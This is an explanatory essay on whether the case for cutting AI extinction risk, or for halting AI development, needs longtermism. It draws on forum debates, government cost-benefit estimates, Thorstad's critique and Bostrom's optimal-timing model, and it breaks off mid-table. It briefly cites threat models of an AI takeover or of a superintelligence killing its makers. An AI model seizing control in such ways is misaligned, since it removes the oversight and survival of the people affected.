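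Two months later, Alexander made a similar argument using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. On that timeline, AI might kill anyone who was under about fifty when he wrote, along with everyone they knew. He thought it inefficient to ask such people to care about the year 30,000 before warning them.

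That July, a 23-year-old British researcher estimated his own chance of being killed by AI, posting under a pseudonym so that the post wouldn't come up when people searched for his name. He combined Cotra's forecast with an estimated 7.9 per cent chance that human-level AI, once built, would lead to catastrophe, and got a 3.7 per cent chance that AI would kill him within thirty years. From British mortality tables, he got a 5.3 per cent chance of dying from anything else in that time. On these figures, if he died within the thirty years, there was a 41 per cent chance that AI would be the cause.

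The 41 per cent sounds worse than it is because he probably won't die young. The 7.9 per cent, as one reader pointed out, also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. He conceded that the size of the danger doesn't by itself make AI safety the most important cause for someone who counts only existing people, because that also depends on how much anyone can do about it. He expected it to be the most important cause if one valued the long-term future two to ten times as much as the present. That weighting shows some concern for future generations, but far less than arguments that count 10³⁰ future people.

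### A truer reason or an easier sell?

A suspicious reader could take all this as marketing by longtermists who had noticed that their real reason put people off and wanted one that didn't. Some of the advice fits that reading. *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?*, from August 2022, recommends extinction as the theme for public relations because more people will accept it and because preventing it is nearly all that longtermists want done anyway. Nanda told a critic that people will put up with only so many weird ideas, so the one about extinction should come first. In 2025 jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, objected to a week of public debate about how extinction compares with other priorities, partly because it repeated the "communicative mistakes of 2022" and alienated possible allies.

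The suspicious reading doesn't fit Nanda, who told a forum full of longtermists that he wasn't one. Nor does it fit an AI safety researcher who posts as Vanessa and has made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission. She values herself and the people around her far above strangers. In a reply to Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, she wrote that the main case for preventing AI risk is that "otherwise we are all going to die", not longtermism. By her standards, a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people would be about as bad as one that killed everyone, because she and everyone she loves would die either way. She also minds that humanity would have no future, but she doesn't multiply that loss by the number of people who might have lived.

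Claire Zabel, to whom Vanessa was replying, ran a recruitment programme at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI risk. Zabel came to the subject through effective altruism and still wanted to improve the future for all sentient beings. But she no longer thought that the priority of AI depended on longtermism, because AI had improved so quickly that the danger seemed close. She doubted that she and her colleagues would have reinvented longtermism as the best way to interest other people in AI risk if they had woken up in 2023 with no memory of the movement and learned how near the danger might be.

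The best counterargument she could think of was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or pandemics who had come to it through existential risk alone. Others report similar histories. In a 2025 reply to *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*, one commenter was sure that longtermist writing had significantly influenced most of the influential technical researchers in AI safety. Critics who say the field grew out of longtermism therefore have a good deal of support from people within it. But researchers who entered the field through longtermist arguments may later find that they don't need those arguments to justify their work.

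Organisations were changing their labels too. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, noticed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist recruitment team had become "GCR Capacity Building". GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, which would kill a large part of humanity but not necessarily all of it. The Longtermism Fund, a charitable fund, had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Barnes guessed that public relations explained nearly all of this, and he thought it wrong to persuade people with one reason while secretly wanting them to act for another. A reader of Zabel's post had raised the same worry, but accepted that you can honestly appeal to people who don't share your values if you're open about your own.

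Zabel answered that for her it wasn't "mostly a PR thing", and pointed out that she had drafted her argument in the summer of 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud that November. FTX's founder had been a leading backer of longtermist projects. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, found longtermism very compelling and was sorry to see the movement drift away from it. But he said his organisation had changed its wording to include donors with either motive. Vanessa complained that talk of PR made it sound as if everyone who did the actual work was a longtermist.

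In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill cited message tests and his own experience with the press as evidence that longtermism appealed to the public at least as much as extinction risk did, and he remarked that many people hate the idea of AI risk. He also thought that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. So a committed longtermist can sincerely say that near-term risk is reason enough for more work on global catastrophes, though it isn't his main reason.

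A commenter called Arepo suggested judging advocates' motives by which disasters they care about, which is a better test than their choice of words. Under Zabel's post, he argued that if you tell people a disaster might kill them and everyone they love, you should care nearly as much about nuclear war and other disasters that would kill 90 per cent of us. He thought that people in the movement largely ignored those, and under Barnes's post he called the extinction pitch "very misleading" for that reason. The charge has some force against a funder who prefers bunkers for a few survivors to measures that would protect most people. It is weaker evidence about the motives of campaigners against superintelligence, since they expect a disaster with no survivors and would oppose it whether they cared about future generations or only about people alive today.

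### The price of a percentage point

Barnes also doubted that the near-term reason was good enough. If it isn't, recruits who accept it have been steered into work that their own values don't favour. Alexander had argued that longtermists and thoughtful people who count only the near future nearly always agree in practice. He could think of exceptions, such as research that raises economic growth by 0.01 per cent a year and pays off over centuries, but he rarely saw longtermists work on such projects unless they also had effects sooner.

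Alexander supported this with a calculation. If seven billion people are alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives on average. Charities like those recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives, would need about $30 million to save as many. He thought that spending $30 million on preventing extinction would probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. At the same rate, cutting the risk by a whole percentage point is worth about $300 billion, so a donor who counts only people alive today should prefer malaria charities if it costs more than that.

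Nobody knows how much it costs to reduce extinction risk. One commenter on Nanda's post supposed that $100 billion would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. He calculated a cost of $1,780 per life, well below the $4,500 or so for a good malaria programme, but only because he counted seven generations of victims. If he had counted only the eight billion people now alive, the cost would have been $12,500 per life, far more than the malaria programme's. Another commenter, Linch, thought that cutting the risk by a tenth of a point would cost less than $10 billion, or less than $1,250 per life if only people now alive are counted.

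Reducing the risk also gets more expensive as people spend more. A third commenter expected the next $10 billion to cut the risk by about one percentage point, but each $10 billion after that to cut it by far less, possibly much less than a tenth of a point. He thought the world would probably spend $100 billion over the next century whatever he did, so his own money would buy only the more expensive reductions. Others in the debate compared the cost with that of GiveWell's top charities. If the first point costs $10 billion, it saves lives about 20 times more cheaply than those charities do, but if the next costs $100 billion or more, it saves them less than twice as cheaply. As the price rises, someone who counts only people alive today would switch back to charities that buy mosquito nets long before a longtermist would.

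All these sums assume that the eight billion people alive today will still be alive when the catastrophe comes. The case from present lives hardly changes if that is five years away, but it is much weaker if it is eighty years away, because most of them will have died of other causes by then.

Advocates disagreed at least as much in 2025 about the cost of saving a life by reducing existential risk. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that people can treat existential risk as a top priority without accepting longtermism. Someone who had helped produce cost estimates replied that the more optimistic one was about $9,000 per life, enough for malaria charities to save two people. Another commenter assumed that a project as expensive as the Manhattan Project, $26 billion in today's money, would cut the risk by one percentage point, and got $325 per life, nearly thirty times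 less. The person who gave the higher figure admitted that such estimates have to be "a little vibes-based" because there is so little evidence about how much any project reduces the risk.

Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project was more confident. In a comment on Barnes's post, he reported that his group's rough estimates favoured preventing catastrophes even if one counted only the next ten years. The estimates left out animals, which could change the answer, because several people in these threads thought reducing the suffering of farmed animals might be cheaper still.

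The case from present lives also depends more on the probability of extinction. A commenter under Alexander's post noted that a longtermist would still put AI first if the risk over thirty years were one in a thousand, whereas others would need a risk of 1 per cent or tens of per cent. He thought the arguments for such high figures were brittle. Advocates who lead with extinction therefore avoid a dispute about future people but have to win a harder argument about how likely extinction is.

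Some people think the agreement between the two outlooks is temporary. In the 2025 debate, one longtermist argued that it exists only because people who care about the present do much less to prevent extinction than their own values imply they should. He expected longtermists to have distinctive recommendations once governments and donors had taken the cheap precautions, perhaps within a few decades. In December 2025, *Why haven’t we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* asked what those recommendations might be, and complained that longtermism had proved boring and impractical.

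Another forum writer argued that longtermism is necessary for taking existential risks other than extinction seriously, because nobody can explain what is wrong with permanent stagnation, or with never settling space, without appealing to the potential of later generations. The argument is right about space, but less convincing about a permanent tyranny or a takeover like the one Christiano fears, which would also harm people alive today. One reader replied that most of the work in question requires concern only for our grandchildren or great-grandchildren.

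### Those who would rather hurry

Most of this debate concerned careers and donations. A halt also delays AI's benefits, and one commenter under Alexander's post gave an example in which the two outlooks lead to different choices. He imagined an otherwise wonderful AI with a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone. Waiting a hundred years would cut the risk to one in a quadrillion. Someone who cares only about the near term would switch it on, while a longtermist would wait. The commenter thought such tiny probabilities were nonsense as forecasts, but they don't have to be realistic for the example to work.

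He also thought that longtermism could count against a permanent ban, because a longtermist who wants to maximise total happiness would prefer a 99 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a splendid future in space to humanity surviving safely on Earth for five billion years. Another commenter pointed out that longtermists need the risk to stay low permanently, because otherwise preventing one disaster only postpones the end, whereas other people may be content if it stays low for as long as they live. A halt that lasted only sixty years would satisfy those other people much better than it would longtermists, if they didn't mind what they missed.

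MacAskill called the agreement between the two outlooks "very fragile" in the same discussion. He compared an extinction-first message with telling people to eat less meat for their health, after which they may eat less beef and more chicken. More animals then suffer, because a chicken provides far less meat than a cow. He feared that people recruited for the sake of their own generation might similarly become accelerationists, who want AI developed faster. A commenter replying to Nanda raised a darker possibility, that people who accept the facts about AI but not the longtermist's values may be willing to accept more extinction risk in exchange for power. The commenter found it fairly plausible that DeepMind and OpenAI had begun that way.

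At least one participant now holds the view that MacAskill predicted. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) favors faster development because it would give the billions of people alive today better medicine, more wealth and more varied products. This doesn't show that talk of extinction turned anyone into an accelerationist, since a person can hold Barnett's position without ever having feared AI. But he reports that people ask him why he doesn't consider the next billions of years instead, a question he almost never hears in other debates. Some opponents of acceleration evidently do fall back on the long-term future. They would need to if the risk of extinction were as low as one in a thousand, because living people might then gain more from speed than they would lose. Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die, can answer Barnett by appealing only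 to the interests of people alive today.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also commented on Barnes's post, thought that reducing the risk of catastrophe did far more good than ordinary charity even for people who already exist, since AI might make their lives more than a thousand times better and perhaps endless. He added that if we value only experiences fairly similar to our current ones, speeding up AI might be better still. These possible benefits give living people reason to avoid extinction, but also not to delay AI too long.

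Nanda has since agreed that the downsides of long pauses look much greater to someone who isn't a longtermist. He still stands by his post because he thinks most people don't strictly limit their concern to people alive today. They care about their grandchildren and what they leave behind, and many regard death from old age as natural and don't expect AI to save them from it.

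## What the risk to living people justifies governments in spending

The advocates who debated the cost of reducing the risk of catastrophe by a percentage point were mostly thinking about donations. Governments have far more money and spend far more to save a life. A donor who can save a child from malaria for about $4,500 has no reason to spend millions on saving someone else, but every year American regulators make businesses and taxpayers spend millions per life saved. They do this mainly to protect people alive today, so their ordinary rules can be used to price the risk of catastrophe without appealing to the long-term future.

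### What governments pay to prevent a death

Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from a hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, a sum analysts call the value of a statistical life. Analysts estimate it by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require to do dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

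An agency multiplies this figure by the number of deaths a rule should prevent and compares the result with what the rule costs. If the deaths lie in the future, it discounts them, counting a benefit ten years away as worth less than the same benefit today. Agencies don't use the method everywhere. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency was giving up its long practice of putting a money value on health when it limits air pollution (Feldscher 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*).

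### Four hundred billion dollars for a tenth of a point

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the method to events that would kill at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, made around 2020, of the risk over the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk stays constant. On these figures, each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

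These figures are old. Ord gave human-level AI only a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2120, and the other AI forecasts that Shulman and Thornley cite date from 2021 and 2022. Christiano now puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent. If he is even roughly right, it makes no sense to spread the danger from AI evenly over a century.

The cost-benefit calculation, though, counts only the amount by which a government could lower the risk, not the total risk. Shulman and Thornley list measures that would cost the United States about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. About $300 billion of this would go on defences against pandemics, including a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new germs. They allow up to $10 billion for nuclear risk and the same for AI. The AI money would pay for research on making systems do what we intend,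 on understanding how they work inside, and on rules for developing them, but no measure on the list would stop anyone from building AI.

They expect the full list of measures to cut the risk of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If we imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They think this is a low estimate, and it probably is, but it is a judgement. The rest of the argument is multiplication, and the table shows their calculation and repeats it for a cut ten times as large.

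| Step | Risk falls by 0.1 points | Risk falls by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death, if a catastrophe kills five people in nine | 0.055 points | 0.55 points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 | 1,815,000 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion | $12.7 trillion |
| Value after discounting for ten years at 7 per cent | $646 billion | $6.5 trillion |
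| Share going to Americans already alive, about 80 per cent | $517 billion | $5.2 trillion |

The measures pass the cost-benefit test because even the last figure in the middle column is larger than their $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley also chose nearly every number to make the test hard to pass. Their value of $7 million a life is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, and their 7 per cent discount rate was the highest that agencies had to consider. Their best guess is that the measures would cut the risk by half a percentage point. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

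By the same rules, the American government should be willing to pay up to $6.5 trillion, about a fifth of the country's yearly output, to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. Alexander's donor would pay only up to about $300 billion for the same reduction, even though he counted seven billion people and the government counts 330 million, because malaria charities gave him a much cheaper way to save lives.

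Ord doubted that the risk to living people was reason enough for such spending. Commenting on a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, he pointed out that Britain has a fifth of America's population and that its government puts a much lower value on a life, so the benefits to Britain would be about 25 times smaller and the same measures would fail a cost-benefit test badly. He also objected that if $400 billion of measures only just pass together, the less effective ones presumably fail. Thornley answered that each measure would plausibly pass on less cautious assumptions, and that small countries could share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but not for a group of countries that split the cost.

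### Why the sum doesn't stretch to a halt

If every percentage point of risk reduction were worth the same $6.5 trillion, 25 points would be worth over $160 trillion, and almost any halt would look cheap.

The value of a statistical life, however, is a rate for small risks. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, considers a person with an income of $60,000. At $10 million per statistical life, she should pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, $10,000 to escape a 1 in 1,000 risk and $100,000 to escape a 1 in 100 risk, which is more than she has. After accounting for how each payment leaves her poorer, he gets $992, $9,210 and $48,600. He finds even $48,600 implausible, since households with roughly her income spend about $54,000 a year on everything.

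The method works for the small cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley propose, but a one-point cut already strains it. At $7 million a life, and before any discounting, each American would owe about $38,500, which most people could pay only over many years. For someone who thinks a halt would reduce the risk of everyone dying in the next decade by 25 points, the same multiplication gives a bill of $1.75 million per American, in a country that produces about $86,000 per person a year.

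A halt could still be worthwhile. People can't pay more than everything they own, so for large enough risks it is more useful to ask what share of their living standards they would give up to survive. We can't infer that share from what they pay for small reductions in risk, such as bicycle helmets. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, instead models a planner who cares about how well people live. Facing an immediate 10 per cent risk of extinction from AI, a planner who is only mildly averse to risk would give up 70 per cent or more of consumption every year to remove it. A more cautious planner would either give up almost everything or decide not to build the AI at all.

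The last result is the closest this literature comes to an economic case for a halt. But the typical person in the model can look forward to an indefinitely long and prosperous life if AI goes well, so she has much more to lose than someone with forty ordinary years ahead.

Shulman and Thornley can add up the cost of laboratories and monitoring stations. Governments could pay for the inspectors a halt requires fairly easily, but its main drawback would be the delay to AI's benefits, including new treatments for people who are ageing now. A halt may also only postpone the danger unless researchers use the time well. The estimate of a tenth of a point was rough, and nobody has a comparable one for how much a halt would reduce the risk.

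### How much to spend against AI alone

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, leaves future generations out of his main calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in lost activity against a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount. Valuing a life at $10 million, he estimates that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to remove a 1 per cent risk of death.

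In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety. Ten years from now, a single event has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. So if the country spends a share *s* of its GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk, in percentage points, is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(10*s*). She should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more to her than another dollar of consumption.

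Jones finds that she should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Because nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran the model ten million times with different ones. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1 per cent in about two thirds. He told Gilson (2026) that "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" before you want to act.

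Jones's 15.8 per cent doesn't fit with the $100,000 he started from. Spending that share of GDP for ten years comes to about $136,000 a person, and it removes only a third of the risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Each person would be paying about four times what the added safety is worth to them. The error seems to come from mixed units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out what the money achieves, but only one year when he compares its cost with the value of a life. This makes the cost ten times too small, and the averages from the ten million runs rest on the same equation.

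If we count ten years on both sides, his equation implies that governments should spend nothing against a 1 per cent risk, about 8 per cent of GDP a year against a 5 per cent risk, and 15.8 per cent against a 10 per cent risk. AI researchers in the large survey he cites gave median estimates of 5 or 10 per cent, though not specifically for the next ten years. His broad conclusion therefore holds for people who accept estimates like those, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent.

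Jones also ran the model for a person who cares about one future generation, as large as the present one, and the recommended share rose from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. With the units corrected, and at a risk of 1 per cent, it rises from nothing to about 5 per cent. When the risk is low, then, whether to spend at all depends on a modest concern for people not yet born, though one that falls far short of longtermism. At a risk of 10 per cent, the interests of living people are enough to justify spending a great deal.

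These results depend heavily on how much spending would reduce the risk, and Jones is much more pessimistic about this than Shulman and Thornley. On his assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on theirs, although most of their reduction may come from lowering the risk of pandemics. He also assumes that companies will go on developing AI, so the people in his model can pay for safety but can't choose to stop development.

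### The overshoot argument

Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, think longtermists shouldn't ask for more spending than the risk to living people justifies, at least in politics. The best-known longtermist argument appeals to the enormous number of people who could live in the future, and a government guided by it would have to do far more than spend $400 billion. Bostrom values a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $700 trillion, more than twenty years of American output.

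Shulman and Thornley describe how such a government might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks. It might also build colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would live in permanent isolation so that they could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund all this, and its caution about new technology might deprive people of cures for their diseases. The argument was supposed to show that governments should do more about catastrophes, but it goes too far, because voters would remove a government that imposed these sacrifices and no democracy would keep them up.

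Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a compromise in which longtermists commit to asking governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens would gladly pay for the sake of the future. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, enough for well-stocked refuges that could help survivors of a catastrophe start again.

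They think longtermists would lose little by this, because the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and each of the rest reduces the risk by less once others are in place. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10 per cent chance that an escaped germ ends civilisation, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would remove half a percentage point. But if a warning system has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would remove only a quarter of a percentage point.

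A longtermist who kept this promise couldn't campaign for a thirty-year halt to AI development just because it would protect trillions of future people. She would have to show that it was good for living people, or that they were willing to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley do say that voters would reject very cautious regulation of technology, but they mean regulation that would slow down even technologies with very small risks. If voters think AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing them, the benefit to living people might be enough to justify a halt.

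Ord denied that longtermism has to demand extreme sacrifices. Most of us believe that people matter equally wherever they were born, yet few of us conclude that we must give up nearly everything for strangers abroad. A longtermist can likewise believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit what one generation must give up, with stricter limits on what governments may force on it. Someone might also feel bound not to be the generation that breaks a chain of ten thousand others, without adding up future lives at all. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that the world spend at least a hundred times more on existential risk than it did then, and perhaps 1 per cent of its output in the longer run. That is several times what Shulman and Thornley ask for, since their $400 billion covers a whole decade, but it would not be a ruinous sacrifice.

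Thornley conceded that some longtermist arguments don't call for too much government spending. But he objected that those arguments don't establish how much a billion dollars must reduce the risk to be well spent.

Ord is right that longtermists can stop short of extremes, but they do so because they accept a limit on the burdens that living people should have to carry. Whether a halt of several decades falls within that limit depends on how much it would burden the living and how likely they are to die without it. The number of people who might exist in a million years doesn't help to determine either.

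### If the danger doesn't pass

The overshoot argument assumes that the long-term future is as large as longtermists say. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that possible people count fully and that more good lives are better, but still finds the stakes much smaller than longtermists claim.

His main reason is background risk, the dangers that remain after we have dealt with the one in front of us. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, which is close to what several longtermists estimate for this one. Humanity then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one century and a 64 per cent chance of surviving two, and adding up the chances for all future centuries gives an expected four more centuries. If ten billion people are alive at a time and each lives for a hundred years, that is 40 billion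 future lives, only five times the number of people now living. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, we can expect 99 more centuries and about a trillion lives. If we ignore the other risks and assume humanity lasts a million years, we get a hundred trillion.

Assumptions about future risk can decide whether a measure is worth its price. Thorstad reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion programme to lower the risk of extinction from biological weapons and accidents by 1 per cent of its current level. One of their three models put the cost at $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. With a background risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, which is all anyone can reasonably promise, it rises to $35,000 to $100,000. The best health charities save a year of life for about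 $100.

The same objection applies to Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, which assumes that humanity will last another billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad points out that to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, we would need to bring the risk per century down to one or two in a million. Bostrom's tiny cut in the risk over the whole future therefore requires an immense cut in the risk in every century, and people alive today can do nothing about the risk in most of them.

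Longtermists answer with what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If that is true, the future is as large as they say. But pessimism about both present and later risks strengthens the argument for drastic measures based on living people and weakens the one based on future people. Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone this century, and that every later century will bring an equal danger, has an overwhelming reason to protect the living and only a modest further reason to protect their descendants. To justify a halt by the vast number of future people, one would have to believe that the danger will be gone for good when the halt ends and that no other will replace it.

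## Whether a long halt is good for people alive today

If superintelligence could cure ageing, a halt of several decades would deprive billions of people now alive of the chance of a far longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published in February 2026, Bostrom tries to work out how long people alive today should want to wait, considering only their interests.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

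Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery for a patient who will die within months without the operation and might die during it, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people already die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, most of us within a few decades.

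He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 more years on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, for a life expectancy of some 1,400 years, and that a failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the probability of failure is *p*, launching gives people (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 97 per cent.

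This result depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom told one commenter that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, and told another that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. Life expectancy is also an average. At a risk of 90 per cent, it is 140 years after a launch, but there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies that day. Bostrom notes that few of us would toss a coin to either double our remaining years or die immediately.

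### How long to wait

A more realistic choice is when to launch, since safety research might reduce the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, people have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year before the launch, and the risk of a failed launch falls by a fixed proportion every year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than it lowers people's chance of living to enjoy it.

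Suppose the risk is 50 per cent now and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it to 45 per cent, which raises the chance of success by a tenth, from 50 to 55 per cent. Only 2.5 per cent of people die in that time, so waiting is clearly better. After about nine years, the risk is about 19 per cent, and another year of research would remove less than two points of it. This would raise the chance of success by about the same proportion as the share of people who would die that year, so the best launch date is 9.4 years from now.

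Bostrom then varies how much a year of life is worth. A person who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year values a year of life a century from now only about a twentieth as much as a year now. For her, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life now and an ordinary 40 years about 18, so she has much less reason to gamble on a launch. She has more reason if life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today. If she is also averse to risk, so that doubling the length of her life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable, she becomes more careful again.

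The table gives the waits he calculates for four combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The second column follows from his formulas, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait if risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year | Wait if risk is 95% and falls by 1% a year |
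|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 31.4 years |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 92.9 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None | 44.2 years |
| People are averse to risk | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 46.3 years |

(The 31.4 corrects a misprint. Bostrom's own table has 14.3, and a reader found the error by running the model again.)

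Most of the waits are short, but someone who thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and that researchers will make slow progress, should want a halt of 30 years or more for her own sake. For people alive today, the wait of 92.9 years amounts to never building superintelligence, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. Bostrom accepts that long waits make sense when the risk is very high and progress is neither very fast nor hopelessly slow.

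His launch dates also leave considerable risk. On the assumptions in the last row, if the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 per cent or more and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 21 per cent. If the risk halves each year, the best time is when it has fallen to about 4 per cent.

Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). According to Bostrom, Jones's planner must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, the planner should run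 the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is about 4 per cent. Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lengthens lives. So for people who are already fairly comfortable, the case against a halt rests mostly on the hope of living longer, and much less on getting richer.

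### When a pause would do most good

Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the dangerous system itself to study, before anyone deploys it widely. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first few months after developers have such a system, by 25 per cent a year for the next year, by 5 per cent a year for five more years and by 2 per cent a year after that. If the system is ready today, the best pause for people alive today is 1.3 years when the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years when it starts at 80 per cent or higher.

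If the system is still five years away and the risk is 20 or 50 per cent, the best plan for Bostrom's planner is to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI's treaty would do the reverse by stopping developers long before they had a superintelligence to study. Amodei's reason for not pausing in 2023 resembles Bostrom's reasoning. He thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much.

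The plan works only if developers can pause once they have built an advanced system. Bostrom admits that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone would soon lose its lead. If China stole the system first, as Christiano fears, its makers couldn't slow down. And if Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence would kill its makers, they would have no time to learn from it. A person who expects all this should prefer to stop before the system is built, even if she cares only about people now alive.

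Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. AI development might move to armies or to countries that refuse to join. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so capabilities would jump when it ended. A temporary halt might become a permanent ban. A critical commenter replied that most of the list describes pauses that fail, and that a proper one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. Scher and colleagues include such limits in their draft treaty. But a stricter halt needs stronger enforcement, and Bostrom thinks strong enforcement could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

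### A break-even test

One inequality is enough to check whether a proposed halt is good for the living as a group. Let *p*₀ be the risk that a launch now would kill everyone, *p*₁ the risk after the halt, and *s* the share of people now alive who will die of ordinary causes while it lasts. Assume that a successful launch would end ageing for everyone still alive, and that this matters much more than the ordinary years people have while they wait. The halt is then worth it only if

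(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*₁) > 1 − *p*₀.

The left side is the expected share of people now alive who would survive both the wait and the launch. The right side is the expected share who would survive a launch today.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people will die over the next ten years, or 7.5 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion. Because the population is ageing, the share is nearer 8 per cent. If death rates at each age stay as they are, roughly 30 per cent of the people now alive will die within thirty years and a little under 60 per cent within fifty. Better medicine would lower these figures. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, has used much higher figures, 49 per cent in thirty years and 86 per cent in fifty, from a table that ChatGPT made for him. The 86 per cent figure can't be right, because about a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen and most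 of them will still be alive in fifty years, which puts the survivors above 14 per cent.

The next table shows how far the risk has to fall for a halt to benefit people alive today. Each entry is the highest risk after the halt at which they still gain by waiting.

| Risk of launching now | Ten years (8% die waiting) | Thirty years (30% die) | Fifty years (60% die) |
|---|---|---|---|
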